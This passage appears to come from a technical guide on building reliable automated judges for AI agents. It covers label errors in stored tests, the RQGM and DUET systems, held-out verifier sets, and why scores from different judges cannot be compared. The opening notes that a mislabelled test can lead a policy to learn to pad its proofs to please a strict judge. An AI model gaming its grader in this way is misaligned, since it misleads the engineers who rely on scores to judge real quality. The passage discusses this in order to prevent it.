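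If an expert misreads the terse proof and labels it "reject", the stored tests permanently exclude the careful judge and admit the strict one. The strict judge passes every test, so nothing in the archive reveals the mistake, and the policy learns to pad its proofs. Stored tests therefore prevent a return to old errors only if their labels are correct.

Wrong labels become more damaging as the archive grows. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a perfect judge has a 37 per cent chance of passing all of 100 stored tests and a 13 per cent chance of passing all of 200. When an otherwise good judge fails an old test, the engineer should recheck the label before rejecting the judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that experts label cases independently, because their disagreements reveal where rules are missing and where a judge should be allowed to abstain.

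RQGM stores a similar collection but does not confirm the labels. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. So after each replacement of the reviewer, RQGM collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer accepted and rewards new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted around 30 per cent of both AI-written and human-written papers, but it agreed with the human decisions 80 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier reviewer. RQGM treats every AI-written paper the old reviewer accepted as an error, although some may have deserved acceptance. It also rebuilds the collection at each replacement, so these tests are not permanent.

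Finding a grader's errors requires more evidence than the grader's own report. In *DUET* (2026), a language model rewrites the grader's instructions each round after reading the spreadsheet agent's log, screenshots of the workbook and the grader's report. The log and screenshots can reveal that the grader misread the workbook. But this model may make the same mistakes as the grader, so a person or a program should confirm an error before the engineer stores it.

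As with policies, the engineer needs a separate held-out set of labelled cases for the verifier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping variants of a task on the same side of the split and measuring how far the verifier's agreement with the labels exceeds chance. If 90 per cent of outputs are acceptable, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time, but its agreement is no better than chance.

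### Comparing scores from different judges

*Grading the Grader* (2026) points out that a grade depends both on whether the agent was right and on whether the grader could tell. Suppose a share s of the policy's answers is correct, and the judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Then

score = s × t + (1 − s) × f

The table compares an old and a new policy under two judges. Both judges accept 95 per cent of correct answers, but the old judge accepts 50 per cent of wrong answers and the new judge accepts 10 per cent.

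| Policy | Correct answers | Score from old judge | Score from new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| New | 70% | 81.5% | 69.5% |

The reported score falls from 77 to 69.5 per cent when the policy and judge change together, even though the policy has improved. If the judge had become more lenient, the score could have risen while the policy got worse. Only scores from the same judge are comparable, so the engineer also has to run the new judge on the old policy's outputs.

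This is why RQGM deletes old scores when it replaces a judge. In a control run that kept them, agent rankings before and after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or higher, so the new judge hardly affected the search. RQGM rescores old agents only when the search returns to them, and it reuses their stored outputs where it can. The epochs also double in length, so even rescoring everything at each replacement would add at most 2B evaluations to a budget of B. For the main runs, which had a budget of 12,288, that would be at most 24,576 extra evaluations, compared with about 75 million for rescoring everything after each evaluation.
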